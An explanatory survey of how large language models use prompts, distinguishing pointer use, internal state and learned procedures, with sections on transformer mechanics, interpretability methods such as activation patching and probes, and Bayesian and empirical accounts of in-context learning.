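# How language models use prompts, internal state and learned procedures

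## What happens between a prompt and an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, called the prompt, and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word comes next. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The numbers that govern the computation are called the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they do not change afterwards. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the parameters of a deployed model as "frozen" while it generates text. The prompt and whatever the model computes from it differ from one request to the next.

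A prompt can affect the answer in three ways. It can select something the model already stores in its weights, such as a fact or a familiar task (*pointer use*). It can supply information that the model then holds temporarily as *internal state*. It can also provide input to a *learned procedure*, a computation that the model acquired in training and that gives correct results even on inputs whose answers it never stored. Researchers have studied these uses in several literatures with different vocabularies. The three-way division organizes their findings but is not an established theory, and there are rival classifications.

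Given the prompt "France: Paris; Italy: Rome; Japan:", a language model answers "Tokyo". That word is nowhere in the prompt, so it has to come from stored knowledge, the facts and associations in the model's weights. The prompt only indicates which of the many things associated with Japan the model should give, in this case the capital.

Suppose the prompt is a story: "The key is in the red box. Anna moves it to the blue box. Ben moves it to the green box. The key is in the". The weights don't store the location of this particular key, so the model has to get it from the text and account for the moves.

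The last prompt is an instruction to put five invented words in alphabetical order: trosk, blimmer, vasp, quorp, fendle. The prompt doesn't give the correct order, and it is very unlikely that any training text contained this list, so the model has to work out the order by comparing the letters.

### From tokens to probabilities

Language models are usually decoder-only transformers, networks in which each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

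Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and both add something to the vector at each position. Leaving out some details, such as how the model encodes word order, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step for token *i* at layer *l* as

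hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ

where h is the token's vector, a is what the attention heads add and f is what the feed-forward block adds.

The running total h is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and information stays in it unless a later layer removes it. Many experiments are possible because the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added so far, so a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and leave the rest alone.

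An *attention head* copies selected information from earlier positions to the current one. At every position it computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To score each available position, it multiplies the current position's query by that position's key, number by number, and sums the products. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that are never negative and sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. At the final colon of the capital prompt, a head could give most of its weight to "Japan" and so bring information about Japan to the position where the model must produce the answer. Attention is the only operation that lets one token's vector depend on another's, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out.

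The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a good deal of research by saying that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. This division of labour is not strict.

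After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how GPT2-Medium, a small early model with 24 layers, answers a question about capital cities. They applied the final output step to the residual stream at every layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. For Poland, the top word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. If the prompt had already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" was the top word by layer 16 and the "Poland" stage disappeared.

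The researchers then tested whether the feed-forward block at layer 19 was responsible. They took the vector it had added and substituted it for the outputs of several feed-forward blocks while the model read a meaningless repeating string that included the word "China". "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across all the countries tested, the correct capital became the top prediction only 21.3% of the time, though its typical rank improved from about tenth to about third. The same procedure worked less well for capitals in a larger model, GPT-J. So a single added vector can account for much of the step from a country to its capital, at least in one small model and for some countries.

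### What stays fixed and what is temporary

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt. They include the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, and the numbers inside the feed-forward blocks. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "parametric memory" in the weights from "contextual memory" in the activations and caches that form as the model runs.

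Most activations are of no further use once the model has produced a token, but it keeps the keys and values in the *key-value cache* because it uses them to process later tokens. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values of every token at every layer. When it generates a new token, it computes only that token's vectors, adds the new key and value to the cache, and compares the new query with all the keys there.

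Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

with the 2 standing for keys and values. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes each, that makes 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 megabytes, for every token. A prompt of a thousand tokens needs about 131 megabytes, against some 16 gigabytes for the weights. Many users' requests can share one copy of the weights, but each text has its own cache. (If two prompts begin with the same passage, the software can reuse the part of the cache that covers it.)

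The cache contains the results of computations on the text, not the text itself. How much those computations have worked out must be determined case by case. After the sentence "Ben moves it to the green box", the cache certainly holds information from which the model can later retrieve the word "green". It may also hold the conclusion that the key is now in the green box, or the model may work that out only when the question comes. Finding out which is true takes an experiment.

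The distinction between weights and activations also helps with a confusing piece of terminology. The pairs "France: Paris" and "Italy: Rome" are *demonstrations*, worked input-output examples in the prompt. Models often do a task better with demonstrations than without, and this improvement is *in-context learning*. The term became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, which tested the model with no demonstrations ("zero-shot"), with one, or with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). The weights stayed the same throughout. In the notation of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), the model simply draws its answer from

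LM( · | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁)

that is, from its probabilities for what comes next after *k* examples and a new input. "Learning" in this sense covers two quite different possibilities. The demonstrations might identify a task that the model already knew, or they might convey a mapping from inputs to outputs that it did not have. With capital cities the former is much more plausible, since nobody could work out Tokyo from Paris and Rome.

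### One answer can involve all three uses

The sorting prompt is mainly an example of a learned procedure, but it also needs the other two uses. The instruction has to select sorting from the many things the model can do with a list, which is pointer use. The five words have to remain available, letter by letter, while the model writes its answer, which requires internal state.

Older results on sorting show that these parts can succeed or fail separately. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so their scores don't reflect what current models can do.

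In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 sorted lists of words with an accuracy of 0.80 in alphabetical order but 0.32 in reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy with numbers was nearly the same in both directions (0.82 ascending, 0.80 descending). Text on the web mentions alphabetical order far more often than reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. These frequencies would not affect a fully general sorting procedure, so what GPT-4 had learned seems tied to the more familiar version of the task.

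*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) asked models to sort words by an altered alphabet, for example one with two letters swapped. Some models worked out the new alphabet correctly but still followed their usual procedure of sorting by the ordinary English one. *SortBench* (2025) found that models tended to change the items they were sorting when the lists were longer. That looks like a failure to retain the input, but a wrong answer alone cannot show which part of the process went wrong.

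The key story can be misleading in the other direction, because answering correctly may require less than it seems to. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used stories about seven boxes and separated out the cases in which nothing happens to the box being asked about. In those cases, a model can answer correctly by copying from the opening description, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it can follow a change.

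### Tools for looking inside

Since behaviour leaves these questions open, researchers also examine and alter the activations. Four methods are in common use.

**Ablation** switches off a component by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, to see what stops working. Merullo and colleagues removed feed-forward blocks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and tested it on questions about the colours of objects. With 24 blocks removed, accuracy fell by 17% when the model could copy the colour word unchanged from the prompt, and by 73%, to almost nothing, when it had to capitalise the word first. They saw a similar contrast with capital cities. Ablation can mislead because an artificial value such as zero may be unlike anything the model processed in training, so some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input. Other components can also compensate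 for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it is.

**Activation patching** replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". A researcher saves the activations from the France run, then runs the Italy prompt with one activation replaced by its France counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation was enough to cause the shift. Patching from Italy into France tests whether the activation was necessary for "Paris".

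Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring a component and breaking it can give different results. If an answer depends on two components together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but breaking either one destroys it. If either component is sufficient alone, restoring one recovers the answer, and breaking only one leaves it intact. The choice of prompts also matters because patching detects only what differs between them. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" picks out activations that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian picks out those that deal with the language.

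**Steering** shifts a model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to average the activations over prompts that produce one behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average over prompts that produce the opposite. If the behaviour changes as expected, v has a causal influence on it. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can fail to carry over to other tasks or models, and that success does not reveal the mechanism, since v may affect several things at once.

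A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used box stories much like the one about the key, and trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question was about reached an accuracy of nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. Probes for which of the seven boxes an object was in stayed below 0.3 for objects the story had mentioned, where chance was about 0.12. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model keeps no running record of all the boxes and gathers the information it needs when the question arrives. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the information might be in a form that a simple probe cannot read, but they also tried several other positions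 in the text and none gave better results.

A probe's high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Given 2, 3 and 4, the network computes three internal values: 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, and 4. It then multiplies the second value by one and the other two by zero, and adds the results to get its output. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first value, but that value has no effect on the output, so it would be wrong to infer that the network adds two numbers and then the third.

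Belinkov observes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that early work largely assumed a model uses the information a probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probes only as a source of hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by intervening on the model. One way is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, and the removal damaged nothing else, the model probably relied on that information. If the answers stay the same, the model may still have relied on it, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere.

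## Ways of classifying how a prompt is used

Before using these tools, a researcher has to decide which uses of a prompt to tell apart. Several classifications exist, and they differ because they came from work on different problems, such as writing better prompts or getting models to rely on up-to-date documents.

### Locating a task the model already knows

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that the examples in a prompt mostly showed GPT-3 which task to do. They called this *task location*, because the examples locate a task among those the model has already learned. Their main case was translation from French to English. A few translated sentences cannot teach anyone French, so GPT-3 must have acquired the vocabulary and grammar in training. Many readers of the GPT-3 paper had thought the model was learning tasks from the examples, because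 its scores improved with more demonstrations.

If that is right, a well-chosen prompt with no examples should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell tried this on Babbage and Curie, two versions of GPT-3, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. In the format of the original GPT-3 paper, Curie scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer format, which put the phrase between the labels "French:" and "English:", scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example lowered this to 27.6, apparently because the model took the example as part of a continuing story, and ten examples raised it to 33.4. On the smaller Babbage, the plain format without examples scored 23.5, slightly below the original format's 25.1 with ten, but a prompt about a "masterful French translator" reached 26.5.

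So examples were largely unnecessary for a task the models had already learned. The experiment cannot show what examples do for unfamiliar tasks, and Reynolds and McDonell thought examples were the best way to convey some tasks, such as those with an unusual output format.

François Chollet's 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* compares a language model to a database of millions of "vector programs", functions that turn some vectors into others. One part of a prompt is the *program key*, which retrieves a program, and the rest is the program's input. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" is the key, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are inputs. The database is continuous, so a slightly different key retrieves a slightly different program. That would explain why rewording a request can change the quality of the answer.

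Chollet called this only a mental model, but he later drew a strong conclusion from it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he wrote that a system that memorises, fetches and applies programs cannot adapt to novelty, and cited the poor scores of earlier models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be unfamiliar. OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public examples, had just scored 75.7% on those puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. In a statement that Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". A store of fixed programs doesn't explain that result. The result might be explained if the model can combine stored programs, but we would then need an account of how it combines them.

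Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, put a second use of demonstrations alongside the locating of known tasks. In *task recognition*, the model identifies the task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt and then relies on what it learned in training. In *task learning*, it picks up a new mapping from the way inputs and labels are paired. They define pure task recognition by an equation:

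p(y | x_test, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The pairing of inputs and labels in the demonstrations makes no difference if the model would give the same answer without being told which label belongs to which input. For example, film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" would be enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if some of the labels were wrong.

Pan and colleagues tested the division with random labels and with arbitrary symbols as labels, but they conceded that the boundary is uncertain. A model might handle a new mapping by relating it to concepts from training, which they said could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

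### Where the information comes from

Research on question answering usually classifies the information a model uses rather than the task. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) defines *parametric knowledge* as what a model learned in pretraining and *contextual knowledge* as what it sees when answering. The distinction is useful when the two disagree, for instance because a retrieved document is newer than the training data. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a *context-memory conflict* and distinguishes it from an *intra-memory conflict*, in which contradictory statements in the training data leave the model uncertain before it reads any document. *Task Matters* (2025) sorts tasks by whether they require contextual knowledge, parametric knowledge or both.

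Unlike the classifications above, *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models use unfamiliar material, partly describes what the model does with the information. It uses the term *context learning* when the prompt supplies new knowledge and the model applies reasoning abilities it already has, and "in-context learning" only for picking up the pattern of a task from examples.

Terms for memory are less settled. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, compare two ways for a model to retain a set of examples. With *activation memory*, the weights stay the same and the model keeps the keys and values it computed from the examples. With *parametric memory*, brief training on the examples changes the weights, and the model then answers without the examples in its prompt. "Parametric" here includes what the model has just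 learned, while in question answering it normally means knowledge from pretraining.

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "parametric memory" more broadly still, to cover weights, activations and key-value caches, as opposed to outside stores such as databases. Separating what is inside the model from what is outside is reasonable in a survey of how to build systems, but it puts the capital of Japan and the location of Anna's key under one heading. Zhang and colleagues distinguish weights from activations, but their "procedural" memory consists of records from earlier sessions that a system can replay, not procedures such as sorting.

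The table matches these terms to the ones used here. The last column gives the main difference.

| Classification | Nearest to pointer use | Nearest to internal state | Nearest to learned procedure | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and McDonell | Task location | No term | A learned function | The located task may involve looking up facts, computing, or both |
| Chollet | Program key | Program input | Vector program | The input is part of the text, not an activation |
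| Pan and colleagues | Task recognition | No term | No term | Task learning needs temporary information and a procedure for using it |
| *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* | Parametric knowledge | Contextual knowledge | No term | Parametric knowledge is what the prompt selects, not the selecting |
| *CL-bench* | No term | New knowledge from the context | Existing reasoning | "In-context learning" covers only task patterns shown by examples |
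| Niu and colleagues | Parametric memory | Activation memory | No term | Parametric memory comes from changing the weights after pretraining |
| Han and colleagues | Parametric memory | Parametric memory | No term | One term covers both the weights and the cache |
| Zhang and colleagues | Parametric memory | Contextual memory | No term | "Procedural memory" means records of past sessions |

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose a broader category in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, counting any use of earlier text that improves later predictions as a kind of in-context learning. Their spectrum runs from remembering one item, through working out what a pronoun refers to, to learning an unfamiliar task. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", for example, a model has to use the rest of the sentence to work out that "it" is the trophy; if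 "big" were replaced with "small", "it" would be the suitcase. They suggest that learning from demonstrations may partly originate in abilities like this, and that different kinds of in-context learning may share mechanisms or interfere with each other. If so, researchers who study only labelled examples could miss the connection.

### Three questions behind three labels

The labels "pointer", "state" and "procedure" answer different questions, which is why the sorting prompt could be given all three. "Pointer" describes what the prompt does, which is to select something rather than supply it. "State" describes where information is, in the activations rather than the weights. "Procedure" describes how the model arrives at the answer, by computing it rather than looking it up.

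Four short prompts show how the answers combine. The entries describe how a model most plausibly handles each prompt, but an experiment might contradict them.

| Prompt | Select or supply? | Weights or activations? | Look up or compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Japan is" | Selects a fact | Weights | Look up |
| "Marta's badge number is 4417. Marta's badge number is" | Supplies a fact | Activations | Look up |
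| "Write the word *blimmer* backwards." | Selects a procedure and supplies a word | Procedure in the weights, word in the activations | Compute |
| "The *dax* of two numbers is twice the first plus the second. The *dax* of 3 and 4 is" | Supplies a rule and two numbers | Rule and numbers in the activations, arithmetic in the weights | Compute |

Like the sorting prompt, the instruction to write "blimmer" backwards involves both pointer use and a learned procedure. Chollet's program key fits this case well.

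The rule in the *dax* prompt comes from the text. To answer 10, the model has to hold that rule temporarily and apply arithmetic it learned in training. Labeling the rule "supplied" and the arithmetic "stored" is more informative than giving the whole prompt a single label.

A prompt can both supply information and select it, as the badge prompt does. The opening sentence supplies the number, and the closing words select it. If the prompt listed twenty people's badges, the closing words would have to select one of twenty numbers in the activations, none of which is in the weights.

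A model does arithmetic on vectors even when it looks up an answer, as the feed-forward block in GPT2-Medium did when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". The difference between looking up and computing is therefore whether the model can also give correct results for inputs whose answers it never stored. A single answer of "56" to "7 × 8" doesn't show whether the model memorised the multiplication table or is multiplying.

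### Retrieving, learning or recombining

Researchers disagree most about how models use demonstrations. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) sort the theories into three hypotheses: task selection, meta-learning and structured task selection.

According to *task selection*, a model learns a set of tasks in pretraining and uses the demonstrations to identify one of them. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) mathematically model the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks. They conclude that, in this setting, demonstrations mainly show which task is wanted and do much less to teach it. Success on a task that was absent from training would count against task selection as a complete explanation.

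In the *meta-learning* view, pretraining gives the model a learning algorithm, which it then applies to the demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a model is meaningfully learning if it reads a truly new definition and uses it to answer later questions correctly. It would be evidence against a general learning algorithm if a model failed on unfamiliar material that a simple algorithm could learn from the same examples.

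According to *structured task selection*, the structured task hypothesis in the paper's subtitle, the demonstrations lead the model to combine tasks from pretraining, and the combination may be new. The hypothesis would be weakened if models succeeded on tasks with no familiar parts, or if their skill at the parts were unrelated to their success at the whole task.

Li and colleagues compared the hypotheses using three sizes of Meta's LLaMA2 and several text-classification tasks. To create a new task, they kept the texts, such as customer reviews, but replaced labels like "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words. The largest model was close to guessing when it saw few demonstrations, but with more it passed 80% on F1, a score that combines how many members of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. On two of the three datasets, it eventually did as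 well as it had with ordinary labels. These pairings of texts and labels almost certainly never appeared in training, so selecting a known task is not enough to explain the result.

They then did the reverse, keeping the labels and changing the words of the inputs by a fixed rule. If the model had a general learning algorithm, it should have been able to learn this too, but the model scored near or below chance however many demonstrations it received. A simple statistical classifier trained on word counts from the same examples reached about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing.

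This is good evidence against an all-purpose learner in LLaMA2, but the comparison is not quite fair. The rule also changed words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" that mark the layout of the prompt, and the classifier did only slightly better than guessing.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, found some learning with a gentler change to the inputs. They replaced only part of the vocabulary, using words of similar frequency, and chose demonstrations containing the words that were replaced in the test question. In the reversible version, a word always had the same replacement ("love" might always become "today"), while in the irreversible version its replacement was random each time. A model can recognise the task from the remaining readable words in both versions, but only the reversible version has a consistent substitution to learn.

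When classifying sentiment in Amazon reviews with 60% of the vocabulary replaced, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on the reversible version and 64.7% on the irreversible one with 20 demonstrations, and 82.6% and 72.5% with 50. Scores were higher on the reversible version in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, though often by only a few points. The model could have gained this benefit without deciphering the text, by learning directly that "today" tends to go with positive reviews. But it must have used a regularity that existed only in the demonstrations, which makes Li and colleagues' rejection of meta-learning look too sweeping. Fang and colleagues also point out that when arbitrary labels are used to measure task learning, the model may still recognise the task from the inputs, which stay readable.

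Li and colleagues more directly tested one version of meta-learning, the idea that models carry out linear regression by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce error. They isolated the relabelling step by giving the model an original label and asking for its arbitrary replacement. Regression did this almost perfectly. On DBpedia, a dataset with many classes, LLaMA2-70B averaged 59.8%, and its scores on different mappings did not correlate with those of regression. The gap in accuracy is evidence against this idea, but the lack of correlation is much weaker evidence, because regression got nearly every mapping right and its scores hardly varied.

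The evidence for recombination is suggestive. In the new task, the model classifies the text and then replaces the label. Across 500 random replacements, success at the replacement step alone correlated with success at the whole task, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.42 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The task was also easier when the old and new labels had a familiar relation than when they were paired at random. On DBpedia, the model averaged 95.8% when the new labels were synonyms of the old ones.

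Li and colleagues then chained synonyms together until the resulting pairs looked arbitrary, with "positive" leading to "tang" and "negative" to "or". The model still scored above 90%, though longer chains were harder. Composition would make longer chains harder, but so would learning the pairs directly, because longer chains pair less closely related words.

The synonym chains show why the hypothesis is hard to test. If almost any mapping could be a chain of familiar steps, success on almost any mapping is compatible with recombination. A researcher has to name the steps in advance and show that the model uses them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their formal account is incomplete and that they studied only one family of models.

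Models also don't combine skills automatically. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks and of a task that combined them. The simple examples did not reliably help the models identify and combine the skills, but explicitly matching each example to a step of the larger task did help. However, the models had to learn these skills from the prompt, while the structured task hypothesis concerns skills from pretraining.

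A more recent version of the recombination view concerns long tasks. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, start from a model that weighs possible tasks by Bayes' rule:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(task) × p(prompt | task)

Here p(task) is the task's share of the training distribution. If a task never occurred in training, p(task) is zero, so the product is zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Such a model can never select the task as a whole, but it can still carry out the task if someone divides it into familiar subtasks and each result becomes the input to the next. Errors add up across the steps, and one badly learned step can spoil the final result. Tong and colleagues take the division into subtasks as given and leave open how a model might find one itself.

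### What a classification has to predict

These disputes suggest that the categories in any classification of how models use prompts must predict different results for at least one change to the prompt, the training data or the activations. If they never do, they differ only in name.

The distinction between task recognition and task learning helps predict how changing the prompt affects a model's performance. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) predicted that a few demonstrations with random labels would help by indicating a familiar task, but that more would do harm as the model began to fit the wrong labels. They observed this pattern in several models, including GPT-4. A model that only recognised tasks would not get worse as more of these demonstrations were added.

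*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities during pretraining and found that they competed. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning overall. Changing the training data could also separate looking up from computing. If every text that connects Japan with Tokyo were missing, a model should be unable to name Japan's capital. It should still be able to write "blimmer" backwards without ever having seen the word, if it had learned the procedure from other words.

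Changes to activations need more care, because an intervention can affect two categories in the same way. If a researcher replaces the activations for "Japan" with those for "France", and those for "4417" with those for another number, both answers may change, even though the model recalls one from its weights and copies the other from the prompt. Removing feed-forward blocks distinguishes the two better. In Merullo and colleagues' ablations, it impaired recalling capitals far more than copying them.

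## Theory and small models trained from scratch

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in a large language model's training text, so it is hard to tell whether a given prompt asks for something new. Theorists avoid this problem by working out what an ideal predictor would do, and experimenters by training small models on artificial data. Because the experimenters made the data, they know every task in it and can test a model on one it has never seen.

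### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning is a side effect of learning to predict ordinary documents. Documents tend to have a consistent theme, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers what sort of document it is reading. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, usually gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can make the same kind of inference and answer "Polish".

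Xie and colleagues call the hidden theme a *concept*. For an ideal model, one that has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model makes a prediction under every concept, weights each prediction by how probable that concept is given the prompt, and adds up the results. If there are finitely many concepts, the integral is a sum. The weights come from Bayes' rule, as in Tong and colleagues' model, with concepts in place of tasks.

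Suppose a model stores only two tasks, A with a prior probability of 0.9 and B with a prior probability of 0.1. If each demonstration in the prompt is three times as likely under B as under A, each one triples the odds in favour of B.

| Demonstrations | Odds, A to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 0.90 |

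If A and B give different answers to the final question, the probability of B's answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over four demonstrations. This would look like learning on a graph of accuracy against the number of demonstrations, although the model already had B before the first one.

Real prompts complicate matters because they are odd documents. In a biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German", so each join between demonstrations adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still settles on the right concept if each demonstration contains more evidence for it than the joins can cancel. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one contains the factor

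exp(n · rₙ)

where n is the number of demonstrations and rₙ compares how well the two concepts predict the prompt. It is the logarithm of the prompt's probability under the wrong concept divided by its probability under the right one, averaged over the demonstrations. If rₙ settles at a negative value, the factor shrinks exponentially. (In the example, B is right and rₙ for A is −log 3.) Longer demonstrations help because they add evidence without adding joins. Some concepts may be too similar to tell apart, but then they also give similar predictions, so confusing them does little harm.

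To check the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. Small transformers trained on this text did better with more demonstrations and longer ones. So did LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and has no attention heads. With the smallest vocabulary, the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and the largest transformer 84.7%.

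The small models also showed some quirks of large models. Reordering four demonstrations could change accuracy by 10 to 40%, and in some settings a single demonstration was worse than none. Reynolds and McDonell had similarly seen one example make GPT-3's translations worse. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout distracts the model at first, and that further demonstrations can overcome this.

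In-context learning failed when all the training text came from a single concept, which left the model no other concepts to choose from. It also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the training text.

### When the right task is not stored

The theory would lead us to expect that last failure, since its proof assumes that the prompt's concept is among the stored ones. A small example shows what can happen when it isn't.

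Two machines, A and B, print strings of Xs and Os. A prints X 25% of the time and B prints it 75% of the time, so each X is three times as likely under B and each O is three times as likely under A. The prior probabilities are again 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The prompt comes from a third machine, which the model does not store and which prints X 60% of the time.

After ten symbols, six of them X, the evidence favours B by 3⁶ ÷ 3⁴ = 9, which exactly cancels the prior odds. The model averages the predictions of its two stored machines and gives X a probability of 0.5. After a hundred symbols, sixty of them X, the odds for B are about 387 million to one, and the model gives X a probability of 0.75. The extra text has made the model more certain but less accurate, because it can only settle on the stored machine that fits best.

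A procedure that estimates the rule from the text doesn't have this problem. One simple version divides the number of Xs plus one by the number of symbols plus two. It gives 7/12, or 0.58, after ten symbols and 61/102, or 0.60, after a hundred, and its estimate gets closer to the true rate as the text grows. When the text does come from a stored task, this procedure is at a disadvantage, because measuring a probability precisely usually takes more text than telling a few candidates apart.

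### How many tasks a model trains on

Whether a transformer selects or estimates depends largely on the number of different tasks in its training data. Much of the evidence comes from linear regression, in which the task is a list of numbers **t** and each demonstration is an input **x** with an output y = **t** · **x** plus random noise. The model sees several pairs and must predict the output for a new input.

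Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, give the ideal predictor for each strategy. A predictor that knows the M training tasks estimates the current one as a weighted average of them:

**t̂** = Σ wₘ **t**ₘ ÷ Σ wₘ, where wₘ = exp(−Σ (yⱼ − **t**ₘ · **x**ⱼ)² ÷ 2σ²)

A stored task loses weight as its errors on the demonstrations grow, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A predictor that knows only the general distribution from which the tasks came uses *ridge regression*:

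**t̂** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X and Y contain the inputs and outputs in the prompt, and I is the identity matrix. This is the ordinary least-squares fit to the demonstrations, with a mild penalty on large coefficients. The formula doesn't depend on the training tasks, so it works equally well on new tasks.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varied the number of training tasks while keeping the amount of training the same. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors on familiar tasks closely matched those of the stored-task predictor, and it could not solve new tasks. With many more training tasks, it could solve new ones. In a set of smaller transformers, the change came at around 2,900 tasks, and beyond that the learning curves resembled those of a model trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Xie and colleagues'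 training text had only five concepts, which may be why their models failed on new ones.

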